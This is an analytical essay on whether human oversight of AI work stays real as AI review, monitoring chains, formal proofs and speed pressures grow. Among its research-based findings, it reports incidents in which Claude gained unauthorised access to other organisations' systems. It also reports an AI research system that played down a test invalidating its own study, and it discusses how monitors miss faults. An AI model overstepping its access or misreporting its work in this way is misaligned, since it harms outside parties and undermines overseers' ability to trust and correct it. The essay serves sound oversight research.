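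The comparison with earlier programming tools is only partly convincing. A compiler translates code into instructions for the processor by following fixed rules, and the programmer decides what the software should do. An agent makes many of those decisions itself. If the programmer did not specify what happens when a customer's payment fails halfway, the agent will choose something, and someone has to notice if the choice is bad.

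Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some evidence on which skills matter, based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, so an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow. A session counted as a verified success when the user achieved the goal and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests.

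Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, while users rated intermediate or better did so in 28% to 33%. In sessions that had run into trouble, novices succeeded 4% of the time and experts 15%. A background in programming made less difference. When sessions produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

On this evidence, the relaxed engineers are partly right. People need to understand the problem more than they need to write code, and a working knowledge brings most of the benefit. But the study measures how often people get a result from an agent, and passing tests is weak evidence that the result has no hidden faults. Dissanayake and colleagues tested for such faults directly, and advanced programmers did far better than beginners. The expertise ratings are also somewhat circular, because Claude based them partly on whether the user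 corrected Claude or the other way round.

Experts also have more to check, because each of their instructions set off about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output on average, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for novices. Knowledge of a field, like coding skill, comes from practice. An accountant knows which entries go wrong at the end of the month because she has closed the books many times. If agents take over that work, her successor will have to learn this some other way.

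### Results that people did not think of

Even reviewers who keep all their skills may encounter work they cannot understand. Understanding a piece of work, in the sense that matters for review, means being able to predict what it will do in an untested case, or knowing which parts are unnecessary. A person can know that something works without understanding it in this sense.

In Anthropic's April 2026 project on using a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one, people chose the problem and how to score the answers, and the agents designed every experiment. The people therefore understood the question and what a good score meant, and they could see which method had won without knowing why it worked. But someone who knew why might have predicted that the method would not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Without that knowledge, people have to run a new test for every new setting, and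 they can only run tests they think of.

Mathematics shows more clearly how long understanding takes, because experts have publicly described their attempts. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by AI, many of them solutions to famous open problems. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans did not yet understand almost any of the proofs, although software had checked some of them line by line. One proof settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for many years. After an evening with the AI's version, she could tell that it relied on a strange recursive construction, unlike the ones specialists had been studying. Much of the rest made no sense to her, and she thought nobody could read the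 paper without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one component was for, it pieced together an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper.

Other proofs were easier to follow. On October 11, Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, outlined the proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. He had expected a computer search for a larger version of an earlier example. Instead, the AI showed that if any such colouring existed, a better-behaved one would too, and then ruled out the better-behaved kind. Outlining a proof is much less than checking every step, but within five days Gasarch understood why the result is true and what was new about the argument.

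The most complete case of people understanding AI-produced work concerns minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect all the points of a network. For decades nobody knew whether a method without random choices could find one in time proportional to the size of the network. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented such a method in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. In a statement that Aaronson quotes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they credit the main ideas entirely to an AI model, 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their part was to verify the argument carefully, then simplify and clarify it.

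Simplifying an argument is good evidence of understanding it, because it requires knowing which steps can be removed. Khanna, Putterman and Song appear to understand the ideas as well as if they had thought of them themselves, and their version lets other specialists reach that understanding faster. The statement describes the order of the work but not how long it took. The case shows that people can come to understand work they could not have produced, which is an exception to the pessimistic view.

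Studying results closely enough to understand them is hard to repeat on a large scale. If each of OpenAI's 372 results took three specialists a month, understanding all of them would take 93 person-years. Mathematicians could manage that for a single release of exceptional interest. A release of that size every month would need more than 1,100 people working on nothing else, each an expert in the right subfield. By November 8, Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) described major results arriving too fast for him to write a post about each, let alone study it.

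### Relying on what others understand

One objection is that hardly anyone understands most of what they rely on. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a person can have good reasons to believe something without having the evidence for it, if she has good reasons to think someone else has it. Experts depend on one another in the same way. His example was a particle physics experiment whose report had 99 authors, none of whom could have done all of the work. He concluded that it is sometimes more rational to defer to others than to think for oneself. On this view, a chief executive who relies on AI copies for a chip design is depending on others just as scientists already do.

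The usual reply is that someone on the team understood each part of the physics experiment, so a sceptical reader could in principle question each author in turn until every question was answered. When agents design, run and report an experiment, people who doubt the result may be able to ask only the system that produced it, or another one like it. The 99 physicists also had reputations to lose and had trained in different places, whereas copies of one model have the same blind spots.

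People can have good grounds to trust something that nobody understands, so the reply goes too far if it means otherwise. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, and they were justified because they could see its effects in many patients. Checking results in this way is real oversight for faults that show up soon and often enough. It fails for rare side effects, and for decisions that people make only once or whose consequences take years to appear, such as the choice of a research programme, so those require somebody who understands the reasons.

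Whether anyone takes the time to understand a piece of AI-produced work depends partly on how much it interests them. Moshkovitz had spent two years on the spanning-tree problem herself, and many specialists would gladly spend weeks learning how it was finally solved. Few people would be as eager to study the script that filters a company's training data.

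## When AI systems review the work of AI systems

When nobody wants to study the script that filters a company's training data, another AI system can review it. This *delegated review* could make up for people's lack of time, attention and understanding, but the fourth premise is that it does not restore human judgement.

### From the agent to the person at the top

Suppose an agent has written the filtering script. Before the script joins the company's shared code, a second AI system reads it and blocks or approves it. A third reads the log of the agent's actions and flags anything suspicious. A fourth ranks the flags by seriousness, and a person reads the most serious ones. Anthropic's monitoring works roughly like this, with about 50 cases reaching people out of 100,000 flagged transcripts a week. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the supervisor's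 task in such a system as allocating attention. She needs rules for when an agent must stop and ask her, and summaries of what the agents are doing, because she could not review every decision in full.

A fault reaches the human reviewer only if every earlier stage passes it on. If the monitor flags 90% of serious faults, the ranking puts 80% of those near the top, and she recognises 70% of the ones she sees, she catches about 50% of serious faults. Training her to recognise every fault she sees would raise this to 72%, but the other 28% would still never reach her. However, if an AI reviewer can block a change by itself, the whole chain may stop many more faults than she does.

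### What AI reviewers add

The main advantage of delegated review is that it grows with output. An AI reviewer is also a running copy of a model, so a company that doubles its agents can double its reviewers by paying for more chips. Each item can go to a fresh copy that has not just approved fifty others, which removes the kind of fatigue that led human testers to approve dangerous commands.

AI reviewers may also find faults that people miss. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic looked back at earlier changes and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat site. The company's engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the reviewer would have improved on the existing checks. If a company's current process lets through 20 of every 100 bugs, a reviewer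 that caught a third of those 20 would reduce the number to about 13.

The result is only limited evidence about delegated review. Anthropic credits the faulty code to its engineers, so the analysis mostly measured how well an AI checks human work. An AI may be worse at finding faults in code that it would have written the same way. The figure also doesn't measure how many good changes the reviewer would have delayed.

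Results from computer security are more impressive. Anthropic had its model Claude Mythos Preview search open-source software for flaws an attacker could exploit. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 that the model had rated as serious. Anthropic reported that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. An AI reviewer that raises so few false alarms saves people a lot of time. But these percentages cover only the flaws the model reported, and it is unknown how many others it missed.

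People also had to deal with what the search found. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities, each after human review, to the maintainers of 680 projects. It knew of 629 that had been patched. Some reports were probably too recent for a patch, and maintainers don't always announce one, but finding flaws had still become much faster than fixing them.

### Delegated review in ordinary companies

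Many software teams already have AI check AI-written code. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review the code those agents had written. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if review looks like an urgent problem.

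In the same survey, 82% said developers still reviewed most or all AI-written code by hand, and 74% said a person always or usually verified what an AI review tool flagged. Verifying flags catches false alarms but not faults the tool missed. To catch those, reviewers have to know which other changes to read closely, and 68% said theirs did not consistently know. Only 22% said their organisations tracked the defects that reached users. The rest lack the most basic figure for judging how much their reviewers, human or AI, catch.

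CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes go out without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and if an engineer has released risky changes without asking for a review, it sends that engineer's changes to a human reviewer. The amount of human review at least depends on results.

### When two reviewers make the same mistake

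A second reviewer is most useful when it catches what the first one missed. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often AI judges err together. Each judge picked the better of two answers to a question, and the researchers compared its choice with a reference answer. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right about 92% of the time on 400 pairs. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 would mean that one judge's errors don't help predict another's and 1 that they always err on the same items.

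If each of two reviewers errs with probability *p*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, both err on the same item with probability

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.08, one reviewer gives the wrong verdict on 80 items in 1,000. Adding a second reviewer reduces the number that both get wrong to about 6 if their errors are independent, but only to about 48 if their errors have a correlation of 0.56. The correlation therefore removes 56% of the gain from the second reviewer, and under the formula the share lost always equals *ρ*.

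The table compares this with a weaker second reviewer, using figures for the small, freely downloadable models that Hossain and colleagues also tested. These models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors correlated at just 0.07 with the leading models' errors.

| Second reviewer | Items in 1,000 on which both are wrong | Items on which the two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 (one reviewer alone) | – |
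| Equally accurate, independent errors | 6 | 147 |
| Equally accurate, correlation 0.56 | 48 | 65 |
| 66% accurate, correlation 0.07 | 36 | 348 |

The weak reviewer leaves fewer shared errors than the strong one, because it fails on different items. But it disagrees with the first reviewer on more than a third of all items, and if a person has to settle each disagreement, the company is short of human hours again.

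Adding more reviewers doesn't solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges by giving each of five small models two kinds of prompt. They calculated that the ten, whose average correlation was 0.21, supplied about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. By the same formula, judges with a correlation of 0.56 can never supply as much as two independent ones, however many a company runs. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives a similar result in its title. This weakens the argument that AI review can grow with output, because more copies can read more items but add little to the evidence about any one item.

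Choosing reviewers from different companies may not help much. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three of Google's Gemini models did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer had more errors in common, but it too found that accurate models shared more errors than inaccurate ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as their abilities grew. If that continues, AI reviewers will become less independent as people come to depend on them more. Even a different kind of AI judge may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two systems built to give verdicts made many of the same errors as ordinary language models.

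Some of the measured correlation may come from errors in the reference answers. When a reference answer is wrong, good judges will all disagree with it and appear to err together. This matters most for very accurate judges, because they make few real errors. The task also differed from code review: the judges compared two written answers, whereas a code reviewer can run the program to get more evidence.

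These studies also measured errors shared by two judges, whereas the claim about oversight depends on errors shared by an author and a reviewer. Another copy of the same model could catch a slip that the author would recognise on a second reading. But if the agent that wrote the filtering script misunderstood the instructions, a reviewer with the same weights is likely to misunderstand them in the same way and find the script correct. The best test would be to plant both slips and misunderstandings and compare how many of each the reviewer catches.

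### Weak judges and strong systems

AI reviewers could also help people judge work they could not judge alone. *Scalable oversight* is the attempt to let a weaker supervisor reliably judge a stronger system, usually with help from AI. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a person, who may recognise a flaw when one side points it out even if she could not have found it herself. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) lists debate among the main approaches, along with experiments in which weak language models judge strong ones and the scaling laws that Engels and colleagues worked out in 2025 for games between weak overseers and strong adversaries.

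In games of this kind, the overseer's chances fall as the gap in ability grows, at a rate that depends on the task. In chess, for example, the standard rating formula implies that a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%, and one rated 800 points below about 1%. Oversight may be easier than chess, because the overseer has to find only one bad step while a deceptive author has to hide them all. If this advantage were worth 600 points, an overseer 400 points behind would succeed 76% of the time, but one 800 points behind would succeed only 24% of the time.

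Intermediate steps can help. If people supervise an AI that is 200 points ahead of them, and that AI supervises another 200 points ahead of itself, each step succeeds 91% of the time and both succeed 83% of the time. Dividing the same gap into four steps of 100 points reduces the overall rate to 80%, because each added step is another chance to fail. The calculation treats the steps as independent, which is doubtful if the supervisors share their errors.

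The result depends almost entirely on the overseer's advantage, and no single figure applies across research, engineering and business. A method that works in small experiments also may not work on larger models, as Anthropic found with the one its agents devised for supervising a stronger model. People therefore can't yet assume that a chain of AI supervisors will stay reliable as the systems at the end of the chain become more capable.

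### Proofs that a machine can check

For some work the overseer's advantage is so large that the gap in ability hardly matters. A *formal proof* is an argument in a language so precise that a simple program, the proof checker, can confirm that every step follows from the ones before it. The check is mechanical and doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof. In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann wrote that he would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it (Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*). It doesn't matter if the AI makes things up, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again.

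Formal proof checking is the strongest reply to the fourth premise. A proof checker shares no training data with the author, so it doesn't inherit the author's blind spots. It is as unlikely to accept an invalid proof from an AI with bad intentions as from an honest one that has made a mistake. Checking also keeps up with the volume of AI work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Claude took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The proof was 13 million lines long, while mathematicians had needed months to verify the original 129-page proof.

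Software proofs have grown just as quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs use. The proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Nobody has to read them, which would take one person about 100 working years at 1,000 lines an hour.

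The libraries came from a Google project that tests software by *fuzzing*, or feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since there are about 10^240 different files of just 100 bytes, while a proof covers all of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 small test programs, which call the libraries, will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to the compiled code, which is what the processor runs, so they would also expose a fault introduced by the compiler. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs before the code met this standard.

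For that property, coverage is complete and the catch rate is as close to 100% as anyone is likely to get. But the guarantee covers only that property, so a library that turned every photograph upside down could pass, because it would exit normally each time. The proofs also rely on a mathematical model of a particular type of processor running Linux, and on the assumption that the test programs use the libraries much as real programs do. People still have to decide whether the absence of crashes is what matters and whether the model is close enough to real machines.

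*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes dividing the work this way. People would stop checking each change to a program and approve only the decisions and contracts that the changes must satisfy, which are shorter, more stable and far fewer, while machines would do the rest. The paper presents this as an opinion, and adds that people should keep the authority to decide even when an agent can predict the consequences better than any engineer, because the project's owners answer for the cost and the risk.

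This would save a great deal of reading, but it makes an omission in the contract more serious. Suppose the contract for a payment system does not forbid charging a customer twice. An agent could then supply a system that sometimes does so, with a valid proof that it meets every stated requirement. An engineer reading the code might have noticed the problem even though she had never thought to forbid it. If AI systems wrote the contracts, shared misunderstandings would return, but in a document that a person has time to read.

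A mathematical theorem is close to the ideal case. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and specialists can check that the formal version means the same thing. Most business decisions and many research decisions have no comparable formal statement. A machine can prove that the filtering script removes every document containing a certain word, but not that a model trained on the remaining documents will behave well, because nobody knows how to express good behaviour as a formal property. Proofs therefore fully answer the fourth premise for a growing part of engineering, but they hardly answer it when the task is choosing a strategy.

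### Who or what the person oversees

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) treats oversight as understanding combined with the exercise of control. The person at the top of a chain of AI reviewers has plenty of control, since she can stop the script or replace a reviewer. But if she knows only that no reviewer objected to the script, she has almost no understanding of it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the real authority over most scripts lies with the AI reviewers and the ranking.

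She can still have real oversight of the reviewers. If she plants faults in the agents' work and replaces any reviewer that misses too many, her decisions depend on how well the reviewers perform. Through them she also has some oversight of the work, for the kinds of fault she has planted. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend checking panels of AI judges against a small set of trusted examples, around 100 in their tests, to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share.

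Somebody has to know the right answers to the examples used to test AI reviewers. This is easy for a familiar bug and much harder for a fault in a kind of research that no person understands. The limits of human understanding therefore affect delegated review too, but less than they affect direct review, because a person can spend weeks understanding 100 test items but can't give every item that much attention. The reviewers' results on those 100 are evidence of how well they judge the other items only if those items contain similar faults.

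Anthropic's investigation of its own security incidents shows that a chain of review can fail before any reviewer reads a transcript. In July 2026 the company used AI to search roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff discovered them in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them. Better judgement by the AI reviewer would not have caught this incident, because the search did not include its transcript.

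Anthropic's wider search of 481 million transcripts then found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of the search. A search that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. These four may also have been unusually alike, because they came from evaluations built by the same partner.

METR has also evaluated Anthropic's chain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Its case rested partly on automated monitoring and reviews of code changes, and the report included a section in which Claude reviewed the risk assessment. Anthropic called harm from known misalignment "likely to be mitigated", but harm from hidden misalignment that affected everything a model did only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

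In October, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. On their account, the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that delegated review works, and the main reason for reassurance will disappear as the models improve.

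The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues called it relatively lightweight, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though Anthropic removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were reading an account of monitors that had read the agents' logs. That version included examples withheld from the public, which led METR to conclude that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

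## Whether organisations slow down to the speed of review

A company that doubts its AI reviewers can have people check the work instead, if it is willing to wait for them. The fifth premise is that organisations will not wait. The evidence comes mostly from software teams, whose agents already write code faster than people can read it, and from AI companies that have held back a model.

### Dealing with a queue

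Suppose a software team has ten reviewers, each of whom can examine ten changes a day, and its AI agents start submitting 300 changes a day. The team can add 20 reviewers. It can release only the 100 changes it is able to review each day, so the queue grows by 200 a day. Or it can review less carefully, by approving most changes unread or spending a third of the time on each. Only the last response makes oversight more nominal. Many teams also pass some of the review to AI. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, more than 12,000 organisations run its AI reviewer automatically on every proposed change.

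Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, shows what it costs to keep the review. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose a change used to take a person eight hours to write and two hours to review, so *p* is 0.8. The table shows how much more a team can produce per hour of work as agents speed up the writing.

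| Speed of writing | Hours per change with a two-hour review | Output with a two-hour review | Output with a 12-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 10 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 10 times as fast | 2.8 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 100 times as fast | 2.1 | 4.8 | 36 |
| Instant | 2 | 5 | 50 |

If people who used to spend a fifth of their time reviewing still review everything in full, output can rise at most fivefold, because by then they spend all their time reviewing. A company can get this gain only once, by moving its programmers to review.

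Before the agents arrived, cutting the review to 12 minutes would have raised output by 22%. When agents write 100 times as fast, the same cut raises output more than sevenfold. The pressure to shorten the review therefore grows as agents get faster, even if managers care about quality as much as before.

Changes pile up in front of reviewers only if the company refuses to release them without approval, so the 45% of respondents to the LeadDev survey who named review capacity as their biggest bottleneck were describing firms where approval still delays work. But a queue can also form when a manager signs everything unread and is often in meetings, so a queue doesn't show that anyone would catch a fault.

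Very high output is evidence that organisations do not slow down to the speed of review. Each engineer at Anthropic now produces over 45 times as much code as in 2024, so each line probably gets less human attention than it did then.

### From code written to software released

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of the extra code ends up in released software. It uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and covers autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, and two kinds of agent. Interactive agents work alongside the developer, while autonomous agents complete a task on their own and return the finished change. The study matches each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier and never adopted it. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A pull request is a request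 to add a finished change to the shared code, and other developers can review the change before it is added.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
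| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 times |

Developers with all three tools changed 17 times as many lines of code as before but released only 30% more software. Some of the gain may come from developers adopting tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, made 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% for those who adopted interactive agents.

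To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues modelled each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and new human effort, such as reviewing, testing or deciding what belongs together. They estimated that the *elasticity of substitution* between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. This means that if human effort becomes 10% more expensive relative to code, a firm minimising its costs reduces the ratio of human effort to code by only about 2.5%. Producing more code therefore does little to make up for a shortage of human effort.

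The formula for a single stage shows how severe this is. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much and human effort stays the same, the stage's own output rises by a factor of

(*θA*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *σ* is the elasticity and *θ*, which the researchers put at 0.75, measures how heavily the stage depends on the previous one. With *σ* at 0.5, the formula is Amdahl's law, and unlimited code raises the stage's output fourfold. With *σ* at 0.25, unlimited code raises it by only 59%. When the formula is applied to all five stages after coding, releases rise by less than 10%, however much code there is. Agents have raised releases by more than that because they also help with the later stages.

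The researchers call the estimate suggestive. They fitted both numbers to the autocomplete results alone and assumed that neither varied between stages.

These results count against the simplest version of the fifth premise, in which organisations immediately release whatever agents produce. They are much weaker evidence that people still review the work. "Human effort" includes choosing what to build and fixing what doesn't work, and the data don't record how long anyone spent reading a change. The model assumes that an agent's output is useless until a person has reviewed it, so it can't be used to test whether people review it. The largest drop, from lines to files, also comes before a developer asks anyone else to look at the code. Part of that drop may reflect agents' wordy code, though autocomplete, whose users accept each suggestion themselves, shows a similar one.

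There are signs that review has weakened. Since early 2025, the number of pull requests merged into public projects has risen well above its earlier trend, so reviewers have not held merges to the old rate. CodePulse's *Analysis of 802,979 GitHub pull requests reveals self-merge rates hit 71%* (2026) reports that public projects merged 90% of changes of more than 1,000 lines without formal review in 2025, up from 83% in 2024. The figures come from a vendor's press release, and many public projects have only one developer, so nobody else can review the changes. But if the figures are roughly right, most large changes to public code already skipped formal review before agents became common.

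Employers can also encourage cursory review through the targets they set. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that committed in mid-2025 to doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A reviewer there who sends back a bad change lowers the company's measure of progress. A target that counted only changes still in use after three months would reward her for the same decision.

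Software that does get released can still find few users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but people's total use of new apps did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months went from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no time to discover them. Either way, publishing an app has become easier much faster than making one people want.

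Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that Demirer advises companies, among other things, to move people to the late stages, such as merging and maintaining software. This preserves oversight. The article also suggests using AI to reduce the red tape around approvals, which could mean removing a pointless signature or the last person who reads the code.

### The economics of verification

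Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that firms will increasingly choose to release work nobody has checked. Their model compares two costs for each task. The cost of automating it is

*c*_A = *H* / (*K* · (*A* + *P*)),

where *H* is how much information the task involves, *K* is computing power, *A* is public knowledge and *P* is the firm's private knowledge. The cost of verifying the result is

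*c*_H = *w* · *t* / *S*,

where *w* is the checker's wage, *S* is her experience and *t* is how long it takes for the truth to come out. That is milliseconds for an error a compiler detects and years for a venture capital investment. Experience lowers the cost by helping her to foresee the outcome, but it also raises her wage, sometimes by more than it saves.

A firm automates a task when *c*_A is lower than the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. It can afford to check the result when *c*_H is lower than its budget for checking. As computing power and public knowledge grow, more tasks meet the first condition. But computing power doesn't appear in the formula for *c*_H, and experience may shrink as agents take over the junior work through which people acquire it. The result is a growing group of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, called the "runaway risk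 zone" in the model.

In the model, firms use agents for these tasks anyway, because they keep the profits while other people bear much of the risk. Suppose a piece of an agent's work is worth $100 to a firm, but has a 1% chance of containing a fault that does $20,000 of damage. The firm would bear a tenth of the damage, and its customers and the public the rest. A $50 check would find and repair any fault. The firm expects to make $80 without the check and $50 with it, so it skips the check. Counting everyone's gains and losses, skipping the check turns an expected gain of $50 into an expected loss of $100.

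Three of the model's assumptions are open to question. The first is that human verification doesn't get cheaper, which is partly true by definition. Once a machine can do a check, such as running a test, Catalini and colleagues count it as ordinary automated work instead of verification, so only the part that needs people remains. The model doesn't establish how large that part will be, and machine-checked proofs are reducing it for some kinds of software.

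The model also equates the difficulty of checking work with the time until the outcome is known. But an engineer can check the calculations for a bridge without waiting to see whether it collapses. And a long wait does little harm if the firm can easily undo a mistake when it appears, as with the wording of a web page.

Third, in the model, only verified work adds to output, and the rest wastes resources and accumulates as risk. This is too pessimistic about agents that are usually right. If the share of faulty work falls from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, the expected damage in the example falls from $200 to $20. Skipping the $50 check is then better for society as well as the firm, unless the remaining faults are much more harmful than those that have disappeared. An organisation that reviews less as its agents improve may be making a good decision.

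Demirer and colleagues' model also treats unreviewed work as useless, but its firms have people review everything the agents produce. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, firms respond to costly review by releasing work without it. We can't tell from the data on releases which model fits better, because a shortage of good ideas would limit releases just as much as a shortage of reviewers. To find out, researchers would need records of how much time people spend reviewing each change and how many planted faults they catch, before and after the volume of changes rises.

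### Three decisions per study

Organisations lose less time to review if people check only a few decisions. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, an experiment from June 2026, tested this with AI systems that carry out economic and social research. In one version, the system had to stop for a person's approval after choosing a question, after choosing a method and before publication. The person approved the method before seeing the final estimates, so a pleasing result could not influence that decision. In this version, fixed programs handled the data and statistics. In the other, the AI wrote its own code for this and moved between stages without approval.

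The main comparison in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) covered 200 runs, half with human approval and half without, on health and population data from Britain and China. Three experts who did not know which runs had human approval looked for critical failures, such as an impossible question, a comparison that can't show cause and effect, or an invented reference. They found at least one in 72% of the runs without approval and 16% of the runs with it. The gap was widest for registers from Qing-dynasty China, where the figures were 88% without approval and 16% with it. AI models' training data probably contains very little about these registers.

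This comparison can't isolate the effect of the three human decisions, because the fixed programs changed at the same time. A further 80 runs switched each feature on and off separately.

| | With human decisions | Without human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| AI-written code | 45% failed | 70% failed |

The human decisions lowered the failure rate by 15 percentage points in the first row and 25 in the second. But each cell contains only 20 runs, so the difference in the first row is four failures instead of seven. Averaged over both rows, the reduction is about 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 40.

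The researchers' method of counting failures also favours the human decisions. A run counted as a success if the person refused to publish a flawed study. That makes sense for a system meant to keep bad studies out of print, but a person who refused everything would have had a perfect score. In the main comparison, 35 of the 100 runs with human decisions fell short of the standard for showing cause and effect, but only 16 counted as failures. At least 19 runs therefore had this weakness without counting as failures, probably in many cases because a person stopped the study or the system toned down its claims.

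One of the studies examined whether a Chinese rural health insurance scheme had reduced inflammation in patients. The treated and untreated groups were already diverging before the scheme began, which invalidates the comparison. A diagnostic test run by a fixed program detected this, but the AI played it down in its early drafts. The problem became more prominent after several rounds of criticism by AI reviewers, and the person in charge refused to publish. That person needed the test and the AI reviewers to reach the decision, but without the refusal the study could have been published.

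The experiment makes it more plausible that an organisation can keep real oversight without reading everything, but it doesn't show that organisations under pressure will do so. The paper's mathematical model implies that full automation is best when the task is familiar to the AI and human decisions add little. A firm that automated on this basis would remove human decisions one by one as its agents improved, and would need some way to notice when a task that looked familiar was not.

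### Companies that held back a model

AI companies have sometimes chosen to wait. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that the delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted it. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related work.

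This is direct evidence against the claim that competition makes slowing down impossible. If a company leads by three months, six weeks is half its lead.

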